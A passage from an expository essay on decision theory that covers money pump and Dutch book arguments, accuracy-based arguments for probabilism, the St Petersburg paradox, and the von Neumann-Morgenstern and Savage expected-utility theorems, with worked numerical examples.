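If the spinner lands on red, gamble 1 is better than gamble 2, since the drinker prefers three lumps to one. If it lands on blue or green, the drinker is indifferent between the two gambles. By dominance, they should prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2. They should also prefer gamble 2 to gamble 3, because it is better on green, and gamble 3 to gamble 1, because it is better on blue. Their preferences therefore form a cycle.

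Mongin raises two objections. The drinker must think each colour is possible. If they are sure the spinner will never land on red, they have no reason to prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, whatever the spinner's builder tells them.

The other objection is that people's preferences may depend on how things turn out. Mongin imagines a climber who does not know how fit he will be next year. He will find Mont Blanc, Monte Rosa and Gran Paradiso equally dull if he is in excellent form, and equally dreadful if he is in mediocre form. He will care which he climbs only if he is in fair form, and then he will notice only large differences in height. If we offer him gambles that depend on his fitness, he has a strict preference in only one of the three cases, so no arrangement of the climbs produces a cycle. Basing the gambles on a spinner instead does not remove the problem, because he is still uncertain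 about his fitness.

A climber who already knew he would be in fair form would have the same preferences whichever colour came up, so the method would work on him. Mongin accepts that the argument is valid where it applies, but objects that it doesn't apply to everyone who violates transitivity.

### Cycles in shops and laboratories

Economists can look for inconsistent preferences in what people buy. In 2011 Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum proposed a *money pump index*, which measures how much of a household's spending someone could in principle extract by exploiting its inconsistent choices. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) explains it with an example. One week a shopper buys basket X for $11 when basket Y would have cost $8. Another week, at different prices, the shopper buys Y for $9 when X would have cost $7. Each time they pay extra for the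 basket they turned down the other time. A trader who could buy X for $7 and sell it to them for $11, and buy Y for $8 and sell it to them for $9, would make $5. The shopper spent $20 in all, so the index for this cycle is 25 per cent.

A household's index is the average over all its cycles. With 25 purchases, there are more than a trillion possible cycles of length ten, so Echenique and colleagues counted only cycles of up to four purchases. Kader used random sampling to estimate the average over cycles of every length, using the same data on the grocery purchases of 494 households over 26 weeks. The purchases of 396 households, or 80 per cent, were inconsistent. The average index for these households was 6.07 per cent, compared with 6.10 per cent when Kader counted only the short cycles. The highest index for a household was about 28 per cent.

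These figures don't show that many households have preferences like Mr S's. All but one of the 396 had at least one cycle of just two purchases, like the shopper's choices between X and Y. A household may have bought X one week and Y another because its tastes changed, because guests were coming, or because it already had plenty of what was in X. The index is also hypothetical, since no trader made these exchanges.

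In a laboratory, changes of circumstance are less likely to explain inconsistency. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided a budget among three assets at varying prices. Each asset paid out in only one of three possible states. Only 20 people, or 13 per cent, made choices that fitted a single well-behaved utility function exactly. But almost anyone who makes so many choices will slip somewhere, and most of the slips wasted little money. On their measure, at least two-thirds of the subjects wasted no more than a tenth of their budget through this kind of inconsistency.

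People also seem to stop before they lose much. Gustafsson cites a 2016 finding by Arkes and colleagues that people do not let themselves be pumped repeatedly. He thinks that those who change their preferences to avoid being pumped have learned the lesson of the argument. But some people may stop because they no longer trust the dealer, without changing their preferences.

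## Betting odds and the laws of probability

Mr S loses $25 because of his preferences. People with ordinary preferences can also face a certain loss because of their degrees of belief, meaning how confident they are in various things. Gustafsson counts arguments about such losses as money-pump arguments too. These arguments matter because expected utilities depend on probabilities. So far we have assumed that the walker's degrees of belief in rain and in a dry day add up to one, without asking what is wrong with someone whose degrees of belief don't.

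### From confidence to prices

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. If the walker is 0.6 confident of rain, the ticket seems to be worth 60 cents. Buying it at that price gives a 0.6 chance of gaining 40 cents and a 0.4 chance of losing 60 cents, so the expected gain is zero. The walker should be glad to buy it for less or sell it for more. The *betting quotient* is the break-even price divided by the prize.

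Frank Ramsey, in *Truth and Probability* (1926), treated degrees of belief as guides to action that show up in a person's preferences between options. Bruno de Finetti, in *La prévision* (1937), went further and identified degrees of belief with betting quotients. Both thought that betting quotients should obey the laws of probability. Under these laws, no probability is below zero, and a statement bound to be true has a probability of one. If two statements can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

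Someone whose betting quotients break the laws of probability is open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that are each acceptable by the person's own odds but together guarantee a loss.

### Apples and tickets

In an example from *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, someone gives heads a probability of 0.6 and tails a probability of 0.7. We offer them 0.8 apples whether the coin lands heads or tails, in exchange for one apple. They value this offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they accept, and end up trading one apple for 0.8 apples. Probabilities that add up to less than one can make people miss out on gains. If someone's probabilities for heads, tails and anything else add up to 0.9, they value a guaranteed 1.1 apples at only 0.99 apples, so they refuse to trade one apple for it.

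The same essay has a more complicated case about two events, P and Q. Someone will buy or sell any number of these tickets:

- a ticket on Q, which costs $0.60 and pays $1 if Q happens
- a ticket on P given Q, which costs $0.70 and pays $1 if P happens, with a refund if Q does not happen
- a ticket on both, which costs $0.20 and pays $1 if P and Q both happen

The ticket on both is cheap compared with the others. A trader therefore buys ten of those from the person, and sells the person ten tickets on Q and ten on P given Q. The trader's gains in dollars are:

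| | Q does not happen | Q happens without P | Both happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tickets on Q | 6 | 6 − 10 = −4 | 6 − 10 = −4 |
| Ten tickets on P given Q | 0 | 7 | 7 − 10 = −3 |
| Ten tickets on both | −2 | −2 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Total | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The trader could make $2.20 in every case by selling only seven tickets on Q. Suppose the trader sells one ticket on P given Q and 0.7 of a ticket on Q, and buys one ticket on both at a price of r. The trader then gains 0.7 × 0.6 − r, or 0.42 − r, whatever happens. This is a profit if r is below 0.42, and if r is above 0.42, the trader can profit by reversing all the trades. So the only safe price for the ticket on both is 0.42, which is the probability of Q multiplied by the probability of P given Q.

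### The theorem and its converse

According to the *Dutch book theorem*, whenever someone's betting quotients break the laws of probability, some set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss. We can check this law by law. Someone who values a ticket at less than nothing will pay another person to take it, and may also have to pay out on it. Someone who gives a probability of 0.9 to something that is certain to be true will sell a ticket on it for 90 cents and then have to pay out $1. The coin case shows what happens when probabilities fail to add up.

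The theorem is closely related to the one about Alice's fruit, with possible cases in place of kinds of fruit. Either some weighting of the cases makes every bet worth zero, or some combination of the bets loses in every case. The weights, scaled to add up to one, are the probabilities.

This does not yet give anyone a reason to obey the laws, because people who obey them might also be open to a guaranteed loss. The argument also needs the *converse Dutch book theorem*, which Lehman and Kemeny proved independently in 1955. According to this theorem, if someone's quotients obey the laws, no finite set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss. Each bet then has an expected value of zero, so the whole set does too, but a set that lost in every case would have a negative expected value.

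Whether obeying the laws of probability protects a bettor from a sure loss depends on how we state the laws. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out, if only truths of logic must have a probability of one, someone can obey the laws and still bet against the claim that nothing is both red and green all over, a bet they are certain to lose.

### Bets before and after learning

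These theorems concern bets at a single time, so they do not restrict how people change their minds. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* credits Ian Hacking with pointing this out in 1967. The grower may arrive at new probabilities in a strange way, but as long as those probabilities obey the laws, no set of bets based on them guarantees a loss.

David Lewis devised a series of bets, first reported by Paul Teller in 1973, that exploits the change itself. It supports conditionalisation, the way of updating that Good assumed in his theorem. The grower's 80 per cent forecast is "wet" half the time, and by conditionalising the grower would then be 0.8 confident of a wet summer. Suppose the grower plans to move only to 0.6. Before the forecast, a trader sells the grower three tickets at prices the grower thinks fair:

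| Ticket | Price |
|---|---|
| $1 if the forecast is "wet" and the summer is wet | 0.4 × $1 = $0.40 |
| $0.80 if the forecast is "dry" | 0.5 × $0.80 = $0.40 |
| $0.20 if the forecast is "wet" | 0.5 × $0.20 = $0.10 |

The grower pays 90 cents. If the forecast is "dry", the grower collects 80 cents, for a loss of 10 cents. If it is "wet", the grower collects 20 cents and still holds a ticket that pays $1 if the summer is wet. The grower now values this ticket at 60 cents and sells it back to the trader at that price. The grower has then collected 80 cents in total and again loses 10 cents.

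The trader has to know the grower's plan in advance. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that someone without a fixed plan can't be exploited this way, because the trader can't tell whether to start by selling these tickets or buying them. So the argument counts only against planning to update in some other way. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) accordingly states the norm in terms of how an agent ought to plan to update.

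The possible pieces of evidence must not overlap either. Dmitri Gallow showed in 2019 that when they do, even people who conditionalise can face a certain loss, much as in the clock example. If you will learn one of two overlapping statements, your confidence that both are true will rise whichever you learn. A trader can buy a ticket from you now that pays if both are true, and sell it back to you later for more.

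### Prices, packages and small change

Real bookmakers do not buy and sell at the same price. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* concedes that it is unwise to do so, because someone who wants your ticket may know something you don't. Alan Hajek begins with a single price and later relaxes the assumption. Suppose a cautious person will pay at most 40 cents for a ticket on heads or a ticket on tails, and will sell either for no less than 60. Nobody can exploit these prices, since the person would pay at most 80 cents for the pair, which pays $1, and sell it for no less than $1.20. But you can't infer a single degree of belief in heads from them. The buying prices also have to be low enough, because someone who will pay 55 cents for heads and 65 for tails loses 20 cents on the pair.

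The step from belief to price also assumes part of the conclusion. In pricing the rain ticket at 60 cents, we weighted the possible loss by 0.4, which is one minus the walker's confidence in rain, an assumption Brian Hedden has drawn attention to. Suppose instead that the person with 0.6 for heads and 0.7 for tails weights each gain or loss by their confidence in the outcome that produces it. Buying a heads ticket at price x is then worth 0.6(1 − x) − 0.7x, which is zero when x is 0.6/1.3, or about 46 cents. The fair price for tails is 0.7/1.3, or about 54 cents. These prices add up to a dollar, so the trader can't profit from the pair. If the person values the apple in the same way, counting it under both heads and tails because they would keep it in either case, it is worth 1.3 to them. The gamble is worth only 1.04, so they refuse the trade.

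Wroński (2015), in *A New Way to Block a Dutch Book Argument*, also attacks the link between beliefs and betting quotients and gives conditions under which someone who breaks the laws of probability is immune to the classical argument. A defender of that argument can reply that the person in our example bets exactly like someone with probabilities of 6/13 and 7/13, so it is hard to see what the larger numbers in the example mean if they make no difference to any choice.

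A Dutch book usually needs several bets, and people may not value a set of bets at the sum of their separate values. Suppose someone has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. They might stake $2 on either of two wagers for the chance to buy a newspaper as well, but they would not take both and risk having to walk home. The value of an extra dollar also depends on who receives it and how much they already have, as Bernoulli's pauper showed. De Finetti kept the stakes small to avoid this problem, but Ramsey noted that people are reluctant to bother with trifles. Stating the prizes in units of utility instead helps with the arithmetic, but we still have to assume that the utilities of separate bets add up.

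### Exploitable odds and irrational beliefs

Even if a person's prices follow from their beliefs, they can refuse to bet, or never meet a trader who would take advantage of them. They might also meet a generous trader. The person who prices heads at 60 cents and tails at 70 could sell both tickets for $1.30 and pay out only $1. Hajek calls this a "Czech Book", and one could argue from it that people ought to break the laws of probability. The argument fails if we suppose that people accept bets they think favourable as well as bets they think fair. Someone who gives heads and tails a probability of one half each will then also sell at 60 and 70 cents, and make the same 30 cents, without being open to a certain loss. Both the Dutch Book and Czech Book arguments assume that the person wants more money.

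Some exploitable beliefs seem reasonable. Suppose someone knows that a statement is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, but has no idea which. A confidence of 0.5 seems to fit their evidence. If the statement is in fact a logical truth, a trader who knows this can buy a ticket from them for 50 cents and be sure to collect $1. But this trader knows more than they do, and as Gustafsson observes, losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. By contrast, a trader can exploit the person who gives heads 0.6 and tails 0.7 by knowing only that person's prices.

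That reply doesn't work for an example from David Christensen. A man has taken a drug that will make him believe, in an hour, that he can fly. Suppose he would sell a ticket on his being able to fly for 1 cent now and buy it back for 99 cents in an hour. He knows as much about this as the trader does. He stands to lose 98 cents, yet his present doubt is right, and it would be absurd for him to become more confident now because of what the drug will make him think. A certain loss from bets at different times therefore doesn't always show that the person's present beliefs are irrational.

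Many philosophers think that the bets only illustrate a fault that exists whether or not anyone bets. They follow Ramsey, who wrote that the choices of someone who broke the laws of probability would depend on how the options were described, and thought this absurd. A ticket on heads and a ticket on tails together pay exactly a dollar. The person who gives the two outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 values the pair at $1 when it is described as a dollar, and at $1.30 when it is described as two tickets. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, defends a reading of this kind and calls the fault "divided-mind" inconsistency.

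This is the most convincing version of the argument, because refusing to bet does not remove the inconsistency. It also explains why the drugged man seems blameless, since his two valuations are an hour apart. But it still assumes that a set of tickets is worth the sum of their separate values, and it does not cover every violation of the laws of probability. For example, someone who is less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem because they haven't heard of the proof need not be valuing anything in two ways.

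It is also unclear whether the fault lies in the beliefs alone. Christensen (2001) notes in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* that Dutch book arguments connect beliefs to preferences, which are not clearly an epistemic matter. He later tried to isolate the beliefs by imagining "simple agents" who value only money, and value it linearly. He argued that their beliefs are defective because they support bets that are certain to lose, and that the same beliefs must be defective in anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the defect in a simple agent lies in the combination of beliefs and preferences, so the same beliefs might not be defective in someone who wanted other things.

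### Accuracy without bets

In 1998 James Joyce gave an argument that doesn't involve betting. We score beliefs by how close they are to the truth, and ask whether other beliefs would have been closer whichever statements were true. A common measure is the *Brier score*. The ideal confidence is 1 in a true statement and 0 in a false one. The penalty for each statement is the square of the distance from this ideal, and the score is the sum of the penalties.

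| Confidence in heads and tails | Penalty if heads | Penalty if tails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.4² + 0.7² = 0.65 | 0.6² + 0.3² = 0.45 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.55² + 0.55² = 0.605 | 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405 |

Beliefs of 0.45 and 0.55 are more accurate than 0.6 and 0.7 however the coin lands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the general theorem. For a wide class of accuracy measures, any beliefs that break the laws of probability have an alternative that obeys the laws and is more accurate in every case. Beliefs that obey the laws have no alternative that is more accurate in every case.

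The theorem requires the measure to be continuous and *strictly proper*, meaning that anyone whose beliefs obey the laws expects those beliefs to score better than any others. The result can fail for other measures. Suppose the penalty is the distance from the ideal, without squaring. Someone who gives heads 0.6 and tails 0.7 then gets a total penalty of 1.1 if the coin lands heads and 0.9 if it lands tails, which add up to 2. The totals also add up to 2 for any other pair of numbers between 0 and 1, so no pair has a lower penalty in both cases.

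A good reason to reject plain distance is that it encourages overconfidence. A walker who is 0.6 confident of rain expects a penalty of 0.48 for that belief, but only 0.4 for being certain of rain. Joyce argued in 2009 for requiring strict propriety in general. He held that for any beliefs that obey the laws of probability, some possible evidence makes them the only rational ones to have, which would be impossible if they made some alternative look just as good. But this argument privileges beliefs that obey the laws from the start, and someone who doubts the laws may not accept that.

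Ben Levinstein raises a different difficulty, which is that how much accuracy matters may depend on how things turn out. For example, accurate beliefs about a stranger's well-being will matter a great deal to you if you meet and fall in love, but hardly at all if you never meet. He shows that Joyce's kind of argument fails if the weight given to accuracy varies in this way.

Accuracy dominance also doesn't settle which beliefs to adopt. Suppose the person with beliefs of 0.6 for heads and 0.7 for tails knows that the coin lands tails 70 per cent of the time. This evidence supports 0.3 for heads and 0.7 for tails. If the coin lands heads, the penalty is 0.98 for the new beliefs and 0.65 for the old ones, so the new beliefs don't dominate the old. The person should still adopt them because of the evidence about the coin.

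The accuracy argument appeals to epistemic rationality, because its only standard is closeness to the truth. It uses the idea of dominance from the theory of choice, but it need not assume that the person wants to be accurate. A man who doesn't care when his neighbour's grandfather was born can still be criticised for being 0.6 confident that it was a Tuesday and 0.7 confident that it was not. The Dutch book argument appeals to instrumental rationality, and gives him little reason to change those opinions while they affect none of his choices. If he does use them to choose, he can accept bets that together guarantee a loss of something he wants, whether the stakes are dollars, paperclips or lives, provided that he treats his confidence as giving the fair odds for each bet and values a set of bets at the sum of their individual values.

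## The theorems behind expected utility

Someone can have probabilities that obey the laws, and preferences that never run in a circle, and still not know what to choose. Suppose a hiker would most like to reach the summit, would next like to reach the lake, and would least like to have to turn back to the hut. She has two routes and knows the chances:

| | Summit | Lake | Hut |
|---|---|---|---|
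| Ridge | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Valley | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

She could rank routes by the chance of reaching the summit and take the ridge, or by the chance of avoiding the hut and take the valley. Each rule gives her a complete and transitive ranking of all possible routes. To use expected utility instead, she would need to know how much better the lake is than the hut, compared with how much better the summit is. She would also need a reason to rank routes by their probability-weighted average utility.

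The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two types of argument for averaging. One is that averaging is a good policy in the long run, an argument that dates from when people averaged money rather than utility. The other starts from axioms about preference and proves that anyone whose preferences satisfy them ranks prospects by expected utility.

### The St Petersburg game

Early writers on probability valued a gamble at its expected money, which is the sum of the possible gains, each multiplied by its probability. In 1713 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli described a game for which this rule gives an absurd answer, and Gabriel Cramer simplified it in 1728. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul 1 ducat if that happens on the first toss, 2 if on the second, 4 if on the third, and so on, doubling each time. Paul's expected winnings are

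1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 4 + … = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + …

This sum grows without limit, so by the rule Paul should not sell his place in the game for any amount. Yet he has only one chance in 32 of winning more than 16 ducats, and Nicolaus thought any reasonable man would gladly sell for 20.

Nicolaus's cousin Daniel published an answer in 1738, later translated as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954). He proposed averaging the utility of the money, and said that a small gain usually adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already has. A ducat then adds half as much utility to a fortune of 200 ducats as to one of 100. It follows that utility is the logarithm of wealth, so every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility.

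If Paul owns nothing else, we can count the utility of 1 ducat as 0, of 2 ducats as 1, of 4 ducats as 2, and so on. The game's expected utility is 1/2 × 0 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/8 × 2 + 1/16 × 3 + … = 1, which is the utility of 2 ducats, so the game is worth 2 ducats to him. Bernoulli calculated that it is worth about 3 ducats to someone who has 10 and about 6 to someone who has 1,000. Cramer had suggested using the square root of the winnings as their utility, which makes the game worth about 2.9 ducats.

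The difference between expected money and expected utility also explains why two people can both gain from insurance. In another of Bernoulli's examples, a merchant is shipping goods worth 10,000 rubles from Amsterdam to St Petersburg at a time of year when 5 ships in 100 sink. Insurance costs 800 rubles, although the average loss is 500. Someone who maximizes expected money would not buy it. With logarithmic utility, the merchant should buy it if the rest of his fortune is less than about 5,043 rubles, and someone with more than about 14,243 rubles should be willing to sell it to him.

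Bernoulli changed what we average but gave no argument for averaging it. His solution also fails if the prizes grow fast enough, as the mathematician Karl Menger showed in 1934. Suppose Peter pays 4 ducats if the first heads comes on the first toss, 16 if it comes on the second, and 256 if it comes on the third, squaring the prize each time. The logarithm of the prize doubles at each step while its probability halves, so the expected utility grows without limit.

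### Does averaging pay in the long run?

Suppose someone can bet on a fair coin, winning $2 on heads and losing $1 on tails. The expected gain is 50 cents per bet. If they bet once, they are as likely to lose as to win. If they bet a hundred times, they lose money overall only if the coin lands heads 33 times or fewer, which has a probability of less than one in a thousand. By the law of large numbers, their average gain per bet will almost certainly be as close to 50 cents as we like if they bet often enough.

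This is a good reason for a casino to go by expected money. It does not help someone who will face a choice only once, such as whether to have a risky operation. A life contains many different choices, but good and bad luck in them tend to cancel out only if the choices are fairly independent and no single one is much larger than the rest. Good luck in small choices, such as whether to carry an umbrella, would not make up for dying in the operation.

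The long-run argument also supports maximising average money rather than average utility. A commenter on *On expected utility, part 1* points out that if someone will face the same independent gamble over money very many times, the law of large numbers favours the option with the highest expected money, whatever their utility function, as long as they prefer more wealth to less. If that is right, the argument does not support Bernoulli's logarithmic utility function.

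Even for expected money, the argument is incomplete. Someone who maximises expected utility may dislike losses so much that they would refuse the coin bet however rich or poor they were. They would refuse the hundredth bet whatever had happened in the first 99, so they prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning, they prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none. They agree that they would almost certainly come out ahead over 100 bets, but they care more about the small chance of losing up to $100.

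Matters are worse when gains and losses compound. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) discusses a repeated gamble whose expected utility grows by 5 per cent a round, while the utility of almost every gambler who keeps playing shrinks by about the same percentage. A coin toss that raises wealth by 50 per cent on heads and cuts it by 40 per cent on tails has this effect for someone who values every dollar equally. On average, each toss multiplies their wealth by (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, but two tosses that land one head and one tail multiply it by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5 per cent a round.

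If many people each start with $100 and play a hundred rounds, their average wealth should be about $13,000, because a few of them will make enormous fortunes. But a player whose coin lands heads exactly half the time ends up with 52 cents, and only about 14 per cent of players finish with more than $100.

Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, conclude that people should evaluate a gamble by how fast it makes their wealth grow over time. They object that an expectation averages over many parallel gamblers, whereas each of us is only one gambler. Their method agrees with expected money when gains and losses are added to wealth, and with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility when they multiply it. The second result requires no assumption about how much people enjoy money. *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) applies the same method to the St Petersburg game, and counts a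 gamble as worth taking if the player's wealth would grow over time.

This is useful advice for an investor who will reinvest everything for decades and wants growth. But it is another long-run argument, so it too doesn't cover a choice that is made only once. If someone has $100 and needs $150 today for medicine, one toss of the coin gives them an even chance of getting the money, and the rate at which their wealth would shrink over a hundred tosses is irrelevant.

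### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern took a different approach, which applies to single choices and to any kind of outcome. They started with a person's preferences among prospects and asked when these preferences fit some utility function. Write pX + (1 − p)Z for the mixture that gives prospect X with probability p and prospect Z otherwise. In a common modern version, there are four axioms:

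- *Completeness:* for any prospects X and Y, the person weakly prefers X to Y or Y to X.
- *Transitivity:* if they weakly prefer X to Y and Y to Z, they weakly prefer X to Z.
- *Independence:* if they strictly prefer X to Y, then for any Z and any p above 0 and below 1, they strictly prefer pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z.
- *Continuity:* if they strictly prefer X to Y and Y to Z, there are probabilities p and q, both above 0 and below 1, such that they strictly prefer pX + (1 − p)Z to Y, and Y to qX + (1 − q)Z.

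The theorem is that a person's preferences among prospects with finitely many outcomes satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the person weakly prefers X to Y exactly when X's expected utility is at least as high as Y's.

We can easily show that anyone who ranks prospects by a weighted sum satisfies all four axioms. We prove the converse by building the utility function from the person's preferences.

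1. Fix a best outcome B and a worst outcome W. If the person is indifferent between them, every outcome is equally good and we can give them all the same utility. Otherwise, it follows from independence that a mixture of B and W is better the more likely it makes B.
2. Take any other outcome x and compare it with mixtures of B and W, raising the probability of B from 0 to 1. At first x is at least as good as the mixture, and by the end the mixture is at least as good as x, so there must be a point where the preference switches. By continuity, a strict preference either way at that point would survive a small enough change in the probability, so it could not be the point where the preference switches. By completeness, the person must therefore be indifferent there. Let u(x) be the probability of B at that point. This makes u(B) = 1 and u(W) = 0.
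3. Take a prospect that gives outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. Replace each outcome with the mixture of B and W that matches it. By independence, in a form for indifference that follows from the four axioms together, these replacements don't make the prospect better or worse.
4. The only possible outcomes are now B and W, and the probability of B is p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ). This is the expected utility of the original prospect. By step 1, the person prefers whichever prospect has the higher value.

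The proof also treats a lottery whose prizes are other lotteries as equivalent to a single lottery with the same overall chances. If someone prefers the two-stage lottery because they enjoy the suspense of a second draw, the description of the outcome should include that suspense.

### The hiker's choice

We can use this method to find the hiker's utilities. The summit gets 1 and the hut gets 0. Suppose she is indifferent between getting the lake for certain and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of the summit and a 0.3 chance of the hut. The lake then gets 0.7.

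On the valley route, she has a 0.8 chance of the lake. If we replace the lake with its matching mixture, this becomes a 0.56 chance of the summit and a 0.24 chance of the hut. She also has a separate 0.1 chance of each, so the valley is as good for her as a 0.66 chance of the summit and a 0.34 chance of the hut. By the same method, the ridge is as good as a 0.64 chance of the summit and a 0.36 chance of the hut. She should therefore take the valley.

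A hiker who minded missing the summit more might give the lake a utility of only 0.6. The ridge would then be worth 0.62 and the valley 0.58, so she should take the ridge. The two routes are equally good for someone who gives the lake exactly 2/3.

We chose 1 and 0 for the summit and the hut arbitrarily. Suppose v is another function whose expected values give the same ranking. Because the hiker is indifferent between the lake and its matching mixture, v must satisfy

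v(lake) = 0.7 × v(summit) + 0.3 × v(hut)

Choosing v for the summit and the hut fixes v for the lake. If we choose 15 and 5, for example, the lake gets 12, the valley is worth 11.6 and the ridge 11.4. In general, v must equal au + b for some positive number a and some number b, so we can choose only the unit and the zero point.

### What the theorem does not show

The theorem does not show that the hiker calculates anything. She may simply look at the two routes and prefer the valley. We worked out her utilities from her preferences, so it would be circular to explain those preferences by saying that the valley has more utility for her.

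The theorem also doesn't show that utility measures wellbeing. Bernoulli thought of utility as something a person gets from wealth, so he could ask how much a ducat yields. In the theorem, the lake's utility of 0.7 means only that the hiker is indifferent between the lake for certain and a 0.7 chance of the summit, with the hut otherwise. Suppose a second hiker would enjoy the lake exactly half as much as the summit, counting the hut as zero, but is so cautious that he too would give up the certainty of the lake only for a 0.7 chance of the summit. His utility for the lake is also 0.7, because the number combines how much someone likes an outcome with how they feel about risking it.

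The theorem also does not show that people who violate the axioms lose anything. *There are no coherence theorems* stresses that the theorem makes no reference to dominated strategies. Someone who ranks prospects only by their worst possible outcome, for example, violates the axioms, so no utility function represents their preferences. We have a reason to criticise them only if we have a reason to accept the axioms, and the money pump arguments meant to provide one rely on further premises. Many people doubt completeness because some options seem impossible to compare, and many violate independence when making choices about large prizes.

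### Continuity and the smallest risk of death

Fewer people dispute continuity, but it also has implications that are hard to accept. Suppose someone would like an extra penny but would not accept any risk of death to get it. They prefer living with the penny to living without it, and living without it to dying. Continuity requires them to accept some sufficiently small chance of death in exchange for the penny.

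Many people who say they would accept no risk of death for a small gain have probably not imagined how small the risk can be. Someone who would accept a one-in-a-million risk of death for $10, and who values small sums in proportion to their size, should also accept a one-in-a-billion risk for a penny. People take risks like this whenever they cross a road to get to a slightly cheaper shop.

Others might mean exactly what they say. They could always choose the prospect with the lowest chance of death, and look at the expected money only when the chances are equal. This way of ranking prospects satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence. We can represent it with two numbers for each prospect, but not with one. But almost everything we do changes our chance of dying at least slightly, so the money would hardly ever count.

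Gustafsson tries to turn this into a money pump. Suppose someone would not accept any risk of death for $1,000. They already have a prospect that will almost certainly leave them alive and $1,000 richer, but carries a tiny chance of death. A trader offers to remove the risk for $999, which would leave them certain to live and a dollar richer. They accept because they prefer this to living with nothing extra, which they prefer to the risky prospect. They would pay the same $999 whether the risk was one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

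An ordinary money pump leaves its victim worse off whatever happens, but here the payment saves the person's life in the rare case where they would have died. Gustafsson therefore needs a new premise, that it is irrational to pay a fixed amount for a change that is as close as we like to no change. He admits that this may be less plausible than the premise that we should not pay for what we could keep for free, and he calls the result almost a money-pump argument.

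Someone can also violate continuity in the opposite way, by preferring any chance of some great good, however small, to a lesser good for certain. Pascal's believer, for example, would give up any finite pleasure for the smallest chance of heaven. The same kind of trader could charge such a person a fixed price for a vanishingly small chance of the great good. Gustafsson calls this fanatical but concedes that it may be what someone should do if the good really is infinitely better.

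That concession weakens the argument. A person who thinks death is infinitely worse than losing $999 has bought something they want, at a price they think fair. Gustafsson also describes a rule that compares prospects by their chance of the worst outcome, then, if these are equal, by their chance of the next worst, and so on. The rule violates continuity, but no trader can pump someone who follows it into a certain loss. To criticise everyone who violates continuity, we have to argue that no outcome is infinitely worse than another, which comes close to criticising people's goals.

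### Infinitely many outcomes

Continuity also matters for the St Petersburg game. The theorem covers only prospects with finitely many outcomes, so it excludes Menger's version of the game and lets utilities rise without limit. Suppose we rank games like his too. If the game has infinite expected utility, so does a one-in-a-billion chance of playing it. Any chance of playing it, however small, would then be at least as good as a modest prize for certain, which violates continuity.

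One way to keep continuity is to suppose that utility has an upper limit, as the economist Kenneth Arrow recommended to avoid the paradox. The drawback is that people near the limit would refuse even small risks. If the limit is 100 and the worst outcome has a utility of 0, someone who already has an outcome with a utility of 99.9 would refuse a one-in-a-thousand risk of the worst outcome, however large the improvement on offer.

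The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* reviews other proposed solutions. Richard Jeffrey thought that anyone who offers the game is lying, since no bank could cover the larger prizes. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson reply that if we give the offer any chance of being honest, its expected utility is still infinite. The naturalist Buffon suggested in 1777 that we ignore any probability of 1 in 10,000 or less, because a healthy man of 56 ignores the chance that he will die within a day. But every possible order of a shuffled pack of cards has a far smaller probability than that, and one of them has to come up.

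Someone could instead accept that the game has infinite expected utility. They would then have trouble with Mark Colyvan's Petrograd game, which yields one more unit of utility than the St Petersburg game however the coin lands. The Petrograd game is plainly better, but both games have infinite expected utility, so it does not rank higher by expected utility.

### Savage's theorem

The hiker knew her chances, but most people deciding whether to carry an umbrella do not know the chance of rain. They cannot use von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem until they have probabilities. Dutch book arguments supply some constraints on those probabilities, but they usually assume that a set of bets is worth the sum of what each bet is worth alone. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage derived probabilities and utilities together, without that assumption. As *Why you must maximize expected utility*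 explains, von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms take probability theory for granted, whereas anyone who satisfies Savage's axioms has a probability distribution as well as a utility function.

Savage starts with preferences among acts, where an act is a rule that gives an outcome for each state, such as "wet if it rains, dry and unburdened if not". To find out which of two events someone thinks more likely, we let them choose which to bet on, with the same prize for either. If the walker, hoping to win a book, would rather bet on rain than on a coin landing heads, they think rain is more likely. We don't need to know how much they want the book, as long as they want it.

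We can measure the walker's probability for rain with a wheel of ten segments. If the walker doesn't mind which segment the book depends on, they think the segments equally likely. If they are also indifferent between having the book depend on rain and having it depend on six of the segments, their probability for rain is 0.6. A wheel with more segments would let us measure probabilities that fall between tenths. Savage didn't assume a wheel, but one of his axioms has the same effect, because it requires that we can divide the states into events as unlikely as we like.

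Once we have the probabilities, every act gives a prospect, and we can find the utilities much as we did for the hiker. If a person's preferences satisfy all of Savage's axioms, there is exactly one probability function P, and a utility function u that is fixed up to its unit and zero point, such that the person weakly prefers act f to act g exactly when

Σ P(s) u(f(s)) ≥ Σ P(s) u(g(s))

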